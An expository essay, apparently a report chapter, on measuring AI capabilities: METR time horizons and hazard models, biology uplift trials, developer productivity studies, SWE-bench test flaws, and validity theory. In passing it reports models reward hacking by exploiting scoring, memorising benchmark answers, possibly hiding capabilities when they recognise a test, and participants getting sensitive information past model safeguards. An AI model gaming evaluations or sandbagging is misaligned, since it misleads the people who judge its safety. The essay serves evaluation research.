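The 50 per cent horizon *h* is the agent's half-life. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has one chance in four of completing Monday's and Tuesday's. To find the 80 per cent horizon, one sets the formula equal to 0.8, which gives

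t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322h.

The 99 per cent horizon is about one seventieth of *h*. Ord's curve needs one number per model instead of METR's two, and he judged that it fitted the published results about as well.

Ord called the fit indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks in sequence, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents are "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". Schaeffer and colleagues used the same compounding of errors to explain sudden jumps. But a constant failure rate doesn't show that agents recover badly. If an agent makes a mistake every ten minutes on average and repairs nine out of ten, it makes a fatal mistake every 100 minutes on average. An agent that made a mistake every 100 minutes on average and repaired none would have the same constant failure rate.

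Ord claimed only that the failure rate seemed roughly constant. He asked for a formal comparison with METR's curve and said that nobody knew whether the pattern would hold for other tasks. In a footnote, he added that some tasks may be easier per minute than others. Averaging over such tasks would make the failure rate appear to decline even if it were constant within each task.

Writers who used the idea didn't always repeat the caveats. *Agent economics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says Ord "demonstrated" the exponential decay. It builds an economic model in which the agent's half-life is the only parameter that matters much, and draws conclusions about more than two trillion dollars of investment.

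### Why the 80 per cent horizon is a weak test

The ratio of 0.32 seems easy to test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's first figures were 15 minutes at 80 per cent and 59 minutes at 50 per cent, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures from the original suite were 27 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of 0.09, which looks like a clear failure.

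However, METR doesn't measure the two horizons separately. It reads both off the same fitted curve, on which

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The ratio is therefore another way of writing β, and a ratio of 0.09 corresponds to a β of 0.58. A logistic curve with the same height and slope as Ord's curve at the 50 per cent point would have a ratio of 0.37. So METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5 is much flatter than Ord's half-life model predicts, but this could have several causes unrelated to how failure unfolds during a task.

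A fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had made all its curves too flat. A few careless failures on very short tasks can also flatten the whole curve, because the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on them. Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length flatten it too. A better test would compare Ord's curve directly with the results of individual runs.

Gus Hamilton did so using the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things survive:

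P(success) = exp(−(t/s)^κ).

Here *s* sets the time scale. If κ is 1, this is Ord's curve. If κ is below 1, the hazard declines as the task goes on. The hazard is the chance that an agent that has not yet failed will fail in the next minute. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that his earlier hypothesis was probably wrong.

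He was puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5 because its long 50 per cent horizon and ordinary 80 per cent horizon had led him to expect a κ close to the human one. Hamilton's estimate was instead similar to those for other models. The fitting mistake could explain part of the difference if it had widened the gap between the two horizons.

Hamilton also found that METR's logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull curve. The two give similar predictions for tasks near the 50 per cent horizon, but the Weibull's 99 per cent horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic's. Ord concluded that horizons at a 99 per cent success rate, which much useful work requires, are deeply uncertain.

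### A declining rate without any decline

Ord's new conclusion has the weakness he had described in his footnote. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The failure rate within each task never changes.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Constant-rate prediction from the first row |
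|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 25% | 58% | 58% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 34% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 12% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0% | 25% | 1% |

The agent's successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easy ones, so a researcher who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more reliable the longer it works.

The mistake has practical consequences. *On economics of ASI agents* uses a κ below 1 to argue that dividing a long plan among several agents is strictly worse than having one agent retry, because each new agent would start again at the high initial failure rate. If the failure rate only appears to decline because the data mix easy and hard tasks, a new agent would not start at a higher rate than the agent it replaced.

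Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that whenever β is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant but different failure rates can reproduce METR's curve exactly. A different mixture of tasks, whose failure rates rise as the work goes on, can also reproduce it exactly. More data of the same kind would determine the curve's shape more precisely but could not be used to distinguish between these possibilities.

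If GPT-5 had an even chance on every two-hour task, six runs of the same task would all have the same outcome on only about 3 per cent of the tasks. METR found unanimous results on about two thirds. Across all the models in the newer data, Nguyen and Fithian report that 83 per cent of the sets of runs were unanimous, compared with about 60 per cent expected under METR's statistical model. These results are much better evidence than the ratio of 0.09 against the simplest version of Ord's proposal, in which an agent has the same half-life on every task. They don't count against a constant failure rate within each task.

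Zhao uses repeated runs to study what happens within a task. In the example above, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is the average of 0.92² and 0.25², or 45 per cent. That is also the chance that a single run succeeds on a two-hour task. The match holds for any mixture of constant rates, provided that the mixture is the same at every length. More generally, if *k* is the Weibull shape within a task,

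P(two successes at length t) = P(one success at length 2^(1/k) × t).

If the failure rate rises during a task, *k* is above 1 and the matching length is less than double. If the rate falls, the matching length is more than double.

When Zhao applied this to METR's data, no model's 95 per cent interval clearly indicated a falling rate. Comparisons between runs launched at different times indicated a rising rate for all five leading models in the original data. In the newer data, the comparison was possible for five leading models and indicated a rising rate for three. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed on people, the comparison indicated a rising rate for none of the ten leading models.

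The method assumes that the mixture of difficulties doesn't change with task length, and that a four-hour task behaves like a two-hour task that goes on for longer. METR's data can't test these assumptions. If either is wrong, a *k* above 1 might only mean that longer tasks are harder per minute. Zhao, the sole author, used AI assistants for much of the mathematics and code but reports having checked the proofs and results. The work still needs independent confirmation. The suggested next step is to run agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task, which would show directly how failure depends on length.

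### Choices that change a horizon

In March 2026, METR published an analysis by Alexander Barry of how much METR's time horizons depend on its methods. He focused on Claude Opus 4.6, the model nearest the upper end of the suite.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
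| Use only unpublished tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |

The second row is odd because the model has better results but a shorter horizon. Without failures on short tasks, the fitted curve can fall more steeply, so it crosses 50 per cent earlier. The 80 per cent horizon, however, nearly doubles, to over two hours. Few tasks are long enough to constrain the curve at the long end, so a few failures on trivial tasks can add hours to the 50 per cent horizon.

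The correction in the third row is very uncertain. Barry estimates that 80 per cent of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of expert estimates within a factor of four. A 20-hour rating is more likely to be too high than too low, because some tasks are rated among the longest only through error. This makes the best models' horizons look too long. Barry can't rule out any reduction in those horizons between zero and 60 per cent.

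The drop in the last row came mostly from five published research tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the published tasks, and Barry suspects the result simply shows how much a few tasks can matter. All the alternative estimates lie within METR's published interval. Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

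Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on the plot mean equal progress. They replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of the time humans take with a flexible curve. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates also predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's did.

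They then plotted the models' abilities, as estimated by item response theory, without converting them into time. After rescaling, these abilities almost coincided with METR's horizons, matching them more closely than the researchers' own improved horizons did. The researchers suggest that METR's plot may in effect measure general ability on the suite, much as Epoch's index does across benchmarks, with minutes and hours as labels on the axis.

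A horizon also depends on what counts as success. METR looks for reward hacks, which are runs where a model gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Reviewers check suspicious runs and change the scores where necessary. Suppose that in ten runs on eight-hour tasks, a model completes the task four times, cheats four times and fails twice. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 67 per cent if METR leaves those runs out, and 80 per cent if they count as successes. The first rate suggests a horizon below eight hours, and the other two suggest one above eight hours. METR faced this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, when different ways of treating cheating gave three incompatible horizons.

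Which treatment is right depends on what the score is for, so statistical analysis of the scores can't settle it. An employer who needs honest work should count cheating runs as failures. Someone assessing what a model could do if it tried might leave them out, since they don't show whether the model could have done the task properly.

### What survives of the trend

METR's defenders can accept most of this because the original paper's main claim was about the rate of growth, not any one model's horizon. Errors that affect all models alike barely change that rate. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, the doubling time would stay the same, and models would reach a month-long horizon 3.3 doublings later, or less than two years at the original rate.

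Kwa and colleagues found that the trend hardly changed when they weighted the tasks differently or altered the fitting. It was similar for messier and tidier tasks. Growth on another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, was also exponential, though faster. On the larger 2026 suite, the long-run doubling time was about 196 days. The 80 per cent horizon doubled every 204 days, but this support is less independent because it comes from the same curves as the 50 per cent horizon, and the two must grow at the same rate unless β changes over time.

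The estimate of recent growth depends more on which task suite is used. For models released since 2024, the doubling time was 109 days with the old tasks and 89 days with the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. METR also hasn't timed people on most of the long tasks, which matter most for this period.

The future path is less certain still. Zhao cites a reanalysis that allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty and compares four paths for the models' ability over time: a straight line (which corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon), two that speed up, and one that levels off. All four fitted the newer data about equally well. Models eventually reach a month-long horizon on the straight and accelerating paths, but almost never do on the one that levels off. METR responds to suggestions that growth may level off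 by saying it has seen no sign of slowing. That is a reason to expect more growth in the near future, but an S-shaped path also looks exponential until it begins to bend.

A forecast can still be useful without a mechanism. A company planning its next tests needs to know roughly how long the tasks should be, and the trend was a good reason in 2025 to start building longer ones. According to the January list, horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper came out. If they had doubled every 207 days, they would have grown only 2.5-fold, and even at the faster rate that Kwa and colleagues found for 2024 models, doubling every 143 days, they would have grown only 3.8-fold. The trend correctly predicted that horizons would keep rising quickly, but it did not predict that growth would speed up, because it includes nothing about what causes the growth.

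## Decisions that rest on test scores in biology and software

A company that misjudges next year's time horizon may build tests of the wrong length. Mistakes can be more serious when a developer uses test scores to decide whether a model is safe to release, or when an employer uses them to decide how many programmers to hire. Both decisions depend on what people can do with a model's help, which a test of the model alone doesn't measure.

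### Expert scores in virology

The Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025, consists of questions about solving practical problems in virology laboratories. The best model in the original study outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists, even on questions from their own specialities, according to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The experts' scores were low, with 21.1 per cent accuracy on the questions that don't need images, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its model. That report gives results for only 107 of the test's 279 questions and warns readers not to treat them as scores on the whole test.

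The scores are low partly because the marking is all-or-nothing, like exact match. Each question lists several statements, and a test-taker must pick out exactly the true ones. If a question has seven statements, an expert who judges each correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole question right 21 per cent of the time (0.8⁷). An expert who judges each correctly 90 per cent of the time gets it right 48 per cent of the time.

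Zhang and colleagues tested whether models that outscore experts give novices expert-level help on computer-based biology tasks. The participants were 10 people from non-scientific fields and 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming experience. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. But the models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices weren't getting the models' best performance. The study was also small, and it measured only whether answers given on a computer were correct.

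### A trial in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks on five tasks that together represent a virology workflow. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. They had chosen the models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, and used versions without the filters that block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the work didn't know who had used a model.

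Four people in the model group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter or raised it to more than two and a half times what it would have been. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate.

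The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but so few people finished that they later combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5 per cent probability of any benefit. The group with language models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, but the steps are not independent evidence, because someone who gives up early misses every later one.

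The trial doesn't settle whether models help novices, because its interval includes both no effect and a doubling. It does make an average benefit much above 2.6-fold unlikely for these novices and these models, but it sets no such limit for models released in 2026 or for people who are better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case.

Their participants used models from roughly the same generation as those in Zhang and colleagues' study, where the benefit was about fourfold. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on questions rather than success at a lab bench. But a forecast of the benefit at the bench based on their figure would have been far too high.

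What would close the gap depends on its cause, and the trial couldn't separate the possible explanations. Models often gave wrong answers on one of the tasks, which better models may fix. Novices may also have been unable to recognise a wrong answer or ask a good question, in which case training or a better interface would help. Some may have lacked manual skill, which people learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. People who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this.

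### Programmers who thought they were faster

SWE-bench Verified, a widely quoted benchmark for software development, contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. A model receives the code and a description of a problem, and it solves the problem if its changes pass hidden tests. In early 2025, the best models solved 40 to 52 per cent of the problems without help. From these scores, a manager could reasonably have expected the models to save programmers time.

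METR tested whether AI tools made 16 experienced software developers faster. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), the developers listed 246 tasks in projects they already worked on, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each one. The developers predicted that the tools would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed the tools had cut it by 20 per cent. The tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed.

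These developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years and had knowledge of the code that the models lacked. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the models' suggestions. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where the tools might well save time, or to later models.

METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools.

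| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the original trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of them, in the later trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the later figures unreliable and thinks the true time savings are probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that stood to gain most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, reports that the follow-up left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged", but that estimate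 had moved from a slowdown to a speed-up.

### More code, fewer products

Productivity measured in lines of code can rise even when the work takes longer. In the original trial, developers took longer to finish when they could use AI, but they wrote 47 per cent more lines per hour of predicted work. Some may have done more than the task required.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The inference depends on the new code being as valuable per line as the old and no wordier, which the trial gives some reason to doubt. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

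A larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), followed code further towards its users. It combined data on more than 100,000 developers with records of their AI use. Commits, or saved sets of changes, rose by 40 per cent with tools that complete lines of code. The cumulative rise reached 140 per cent with interactive agents and 180 per cent with autonomous ones. Releases rose by only about 30 per cent, according to *Code vs. ship*, an investors' newsletter that summarises the paper. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

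They explain the difference by bottlenecks in the work that people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. Economists often describe such a case with a formula that, with equal weights on the two inputs, becomes

output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3).

If both inputs start at 1 and the AI input rises to 2.8, an increase of 180 per cent, output rises by only 24 per cent. Even unlimited AI effort would raise output by no more than 26 per cent unless people also did more. The equal weights are only illustrative, but the example shows how a large gain at one stage can produce only a small gain in final output.

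Reviewing other people's code is a likely bottleneck. *Vibe Coding* cites data that the analytics company Faros AI collected on 22,000 developers, in which review time and bugs grew several times faster than individual output.

### Passing the tests and fixing the problem

Part of the gap between benchmark scores and performance at work comes from how the benchmark is marked. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, without telling them who or what had written each change. The maintainers would have rejected about half the changes that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. They accepted only 68 per cent of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted. Some of the rejected AI changes were badly written, while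 others broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't produce acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. The most recent model in the study dates from late 2025, and later ones might do better.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

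The 59.4 per cent applies only to problems chosen because a model had trouble with them. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16 per cent. If no model could pass those honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent, and writing better code could add only about three points to the best published score, which was already 80.9 per cent.

A model could still score higher by reproducing answers from its training data. The problems come from public software projects that AI developers train on, and OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a detail from the project's later release notes.

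METR's maintainers found far fewer faulty tests. They looked at changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and they considered a failed change acceptable on only one problem. Both results can be right, because OpenAI had picked the problems most likely to have faults, and a maintainer might reject a change that works but is poorly written. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the benchmark's reputation, since Anthropic's models had led on it for most of its history. But the examples in OpenAI's audit are specific enough for others to check.

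OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best models had reached 80.3 per cent, so they must have passed some broken tasks. Some tests were so undemanding that an incomplete fix could pass. Flaws in a benchmark can thus raise or lower scores, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel.

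### From scores to thresholds

These benchmarks also matter for safety. Leading developers publish safety frameworks, policies that list dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards each level requires. OpenAI uses evaluations in decisions under its policy, the Preparedness Framework, and warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent a safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to use.

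A threshold usually concerns a real-world effect that no score measures directly, such as whether a model would substantially help someone with little training make a biological weapon. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections. Zhang and colleagues report that trials in which novices did notably better at planning how to acquire such weapons contributed to the decision. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, but did not claim to have shown that it had.

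Another kind of threshold concerns how much a model speeds up AI research. A benchmark can show that a model completes set tasks, but not how much it speeds up a laboratory's research, so Anthropic also asks its staff. Its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report published with the model, includes a poll of 130 people, according to METR (2026). The cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 used surveys of fewer than 20 people. Readers who use these cards to judge the pace of research must rely partly on people's opinions of their own productivity.

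Those opinions may be very inaccurate, as the 16 developers' were, by about 40 percentage points. METR asked 349 technical workers similar questions in early 2026. The median respondent reported working about three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of the work had increased by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. One likely reason for the difference is that people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. METR advises companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to survey managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work.

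Test results also have a legal role in the European Union. The AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including evaluating the models and trying to make them misbehave. A model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which regulators can assess with benchmarks among other tools. The Act presumes such capabilities once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, although a provider can argue that its model is an exception. The number of operations is easy to count and hard to dispute, but it indicates potential harm even less directly than a test score does.

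### Precaution and overattribution

A developer can defend acting on weak evidence by pointing to the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that a model gives dangerous help, *H* the harm if it does so without safeguards, and *C* the cost of safeguards that would prevent the harm. On average, the safeguards are worth having if

*p* × *H* > *C*.

If the potential harm is 1,000 times as great as the cost of safeguards, a probability of just over 0.1 per cent is enough to justify them. A developer can therefore adopt safeguards without believing that the model is dangerous, so it is a mistake to cite them later as proof of the capability.

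A deeper objection to behavioural tests is that people readily see thought and intention in machines, as users of the early chatbot ELIZA did in the 1960s. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have warned that researchers may therefore credit a model that does well on a test with abilities it lacks. Testers' alarm over a harmless model could then delay useful products and distract from existing harms. The resulting advice, which the philosopher Bruce Rushing calls the overattribution heuristic, is that behaviour is no evidence of a cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to expect the ability, such as the right kind of internal representation.

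Rushing (2024) argues in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* that this advice has an absurd consequence. Suppose a critic assigns these probabilities to the claim that a model understands language.

| | Model passes the test | Model fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| It has the right representations | 80% | 60% |
| It lacks them | 20% | 10% |

In both rows, a pass raises the probability that the model understands. But the heuristic requires that a pass leave the overall probability unchanged, say at 30 per cent, for someone who doesn't know which row applies. That is possible only if 17 per cent of the models that pass have the right representations, compared with 40 per cent of those that fail. The critic would then have to treat failure as a sign of the representations that are supposed to make understanding possible. Rushing proves that the same reversal follows for any numbers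 that fit the heuristic.

The proof refutes the claim that behaviour is *no* evidence. Rushing argues that the weaker claim that behaviour is very slight evidence leads either to the same reversal or to the view that sophisticated behaviour is common in the world. That view seems less absurd for language models than for rocks or chimpanzees, since developers train the models to produce fluent and knowledgeable text. A critic could accept that view and still say that a particular test is poor at separating capable models from incapable ones.

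The strength of a test result as evidence of a capability depends on how much more often models that have the capability would produce it than models that lack it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model could help novices do serious harm. If 95 per cent of models that could do so would pass a written test, but so would 80 per cent of those that couldn't, a pass raises the probability only to about 12 per cent. If the harm would be 1,000 times the cost of safeguards, either probability justifies them, so the decision rests mostly on the stakes and the developer's initial estimate.

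Safeguards adopted as a precaution also have to work. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

### When a failed test looks like safety

Likewise, a low score is reassuring only if a dangerous model would probably have scored higher. A capable model may fail because the testers prompted it badly or gave it one attempt without feedback, or because the marking rejected a correct answer. Rushing also mentions that a model might recognise a test and hide what it can do, but he sets this worry aside to concentrate on overattribution.

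A trial can also miss a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people finished, their trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, which would have raised the completion rate from about 6.6 to 12.4 per cent. Suppose an official thinks such a doubling and no effect are equally likely, then learns only that the result was not statistically significant. A trial of this size would give that result 64 per cent of the time if the odds had doubled, and about 95 per cent of the time if there were no effect. The official should therefore lower the probability of a doubling from 50 per cent to about 40. The detailed results are mixed: slightly fewer people finished with models than without, but the pooled analysis favours some benefit. None of these results would justify treating the models as harmless.

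## How evaluators can keep scores and explanations apart

To weigh a test result properly, an official needs to know what the test's makers meant to measure and why a score should count as evidence of it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often the makers of language-model benchmarks supply that information.

### What benchmark papers report

The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189 of them. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then screened out papers that didn't introduce a suitable benchmark, and 29 experts reviewed the remaining 522 by hand. They kept 445 and recorded how each paper defined its subject, chose its questions, scored the answers and defended its claims.

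| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Defined what it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures this | 53.4% |
| Compared the models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Reported uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions were for contested terms such as "harmlessness", so only about 41 per cent of the papers (0.782 × 0.522) gave a definition that most researchers would accept. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

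These percentages are rough. One main reviewer coded each paper, and when a second reviewer independently coded 46 of them, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean giving the same answer about 76 per cent of the time. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. It measures what researchers wrote down, so a sound benchmark described in a careless paper would make the field look worse.

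Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the ability being tested, keep other abilities out of the score, choose representative questions, admit the limits of reused data, check whether models saw the questions in training, report uncertainty, study the errors and justify the final claim. The limits of reused data are easy to overlook. For example, the AIME mathematics competition bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and a model's score on them may say little about how it handles awkward numbers. Studying the errors can also reveal a fault that the average score doesn't show. If most of a model's wrong answers are right numbers in the wrong format, the benchmark is partly testing formatting.

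### Three accounts of validity

The advice to justify the claim leaves open what a justification must contain. Psychologists have three main accounts of this, and *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares them as foundations for testing language models.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a web of predicted relations between abilities and test results. Suppose a model gets 92 of 100 school mathematics problems right. Before calling this reasoning, an evaluator using their approach would write down predictions, for example that models that do well on this test also do well on logic puzzles and tests of working memory, and that their scores are unrelated to scores for emotional intelligence. If the scores of many models fit these predictions,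 the test measures reasoning as the network defines it.

Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane proposed judging the uses of a test's scores rather than the test itself, with a separate argument for each use. Kane divides the argument into steps: from the answers to a score, from the score to performance on other questions of the same kind, and from that performance to behaviour outside the test. A school that wants to use the model as a tutor needs evidence for the last step, because a model can solve problems without being able to explain them to a child. A researcher who only wants to compare two models on such problems may not need that evidence.

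Under the most demanding standard, which Denny Borsboom and two colleagues set in 2004, a test measures reasoning only if reasoning exists in whatever takes the test and differences in it cause the differences in scores. A strong pattern of correlations isn't enough. In Thomson's model, many small skills produce the scores rather than a single general ability, so a test of general ability could meet Cronbach and Meehl's condition but not Borsboom's.

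### The case for networks

Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account. He thinks it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning, rather than behave in ways people associate with reasoning. A defender of Borsboom could cite research on models' internal workings, but Freiesleben replies that this research has mostly succeeded on narrow things, such as facts about Paris, the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, or addition. He finds Messick and Kane's account more usable but too vague about what a test is supposed to measure, and notes that Kane thought theoretical constructs usually need a network.

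In his procedure, evaluators first draw the network, then build a benchmark for each narrow task in it, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. They combine the task scores into a score for each ability and check whether the abilities correlate as predicted. If they don't, the evaluators change the benchmarks or the network. Borsboom had objected that few psychological terms have enough known relations to define them. Freiesleben answers that this may be because it is hard to give the same people dozens of tests, whereas an evaluator can easily give a language model dozens more.

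Even when there are plenty of tests, they are still hard to interpret. Differences in the models' age or size, as in Epoch's mixture of old and new models, can make two benchmarks correlate even if nothing else connects them. If the network predicted no correlation, an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the benchmarks were at fault. Comparing models of similar size and age would help, but it would leave fewer models to compare.

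Correlations describe how scores vary across models, so they don't show how any single model got its score. A network of correlations could fit 200 models well even if one of them got its high reasoning score by recalling the answers. Evaluators need to test that model separately before claiming that it reasons.

The most serious worry is where the network comes from. Freiesleben suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human abilities that places narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning above them and a general factor at the top. He admits it may not fit language models, but he has a good reason for trying it. When people hear that a model reasons, they expect it to have the abilities that go with reasoning in a person. Those expectations are reasonable if the human network holds for models, but otherwise the word "reasons" will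 mislead them.

Some evidence counts against the human network, such as Ilić and Gignac's failed attempt to group benchmarks by a theory of human abilities. Freiesleben also cites studies in which models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which people seldom do. But he advises evaluators to suspect the benchmarks first when theory and data conflict, because benchmark design is still immature. Doing this once or twice is sensible, but if evaluators kept rebuilding the benchmarks until the scores matched a theory of human abilities, they would repeat the mistake of experimenters after Kelley, who collected only the kind of data their theory could use. Evaluators could guard against this by agreeing beforehand which results would make them give up the human network.

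### Stating the claim before the test

Several researchers have proposed forms or procedures that make evaluators state their assumptions before anyone interprets the score.

| Proposal | What the evaluator writes down |
|---|---|
| Evaluation Card | What a higher score means, whether the tasks share underlying skills, which conditions vary, and whether another theory of capability gives the same result |
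| Theory Trace Card | A theory of the ability, the parts of it that the test covers, the task and scoring, and the limits of the conclusion |
| Epistematics | The claimed ability, the theory behind it, what a system would need in order to have it, and whether the test could tell such a system from an imitation |

On Jo and Wilson's Evaluation Card, an evaluator using the school mathematics test might write that a higher score means more correct answers on average, that the problems require both reading and arithmetic, and that every model received one wording of each problem and no earlier conversation. The last entry on the card is the most likely to change a conclusion, because it requires a new calculation. In Jo and Wilson's experiment, estimates of social reasoning rose markedly under a different theory. This shows why the choice of theory matters, but not that filling in a card leads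 evaluators to choose better or readers to be more careful.

*Theory Trace Card* (Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues, 2026), which deals with social abilities, opens with the example of Tessa, a chatbot that the American National Eating Disorder Association introduced to support people with eating disorders. The association withdrew it in 2023 after it gave advice on losing weight and cutting calories. The paper points out that many tests of empathy only require a model to name a speaker's emotion. One psychological theory divides empathy into sharing a feeling, telling one's own feelings from another's, taking the other person's perspective and controlling one's own emotions. According to the paper's sample card, a test that asks for the right emotion label covers only perspective-taking. A reader of the card would see that a high score is poor evidence that a chatbot can safely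 comfort someone in distress.

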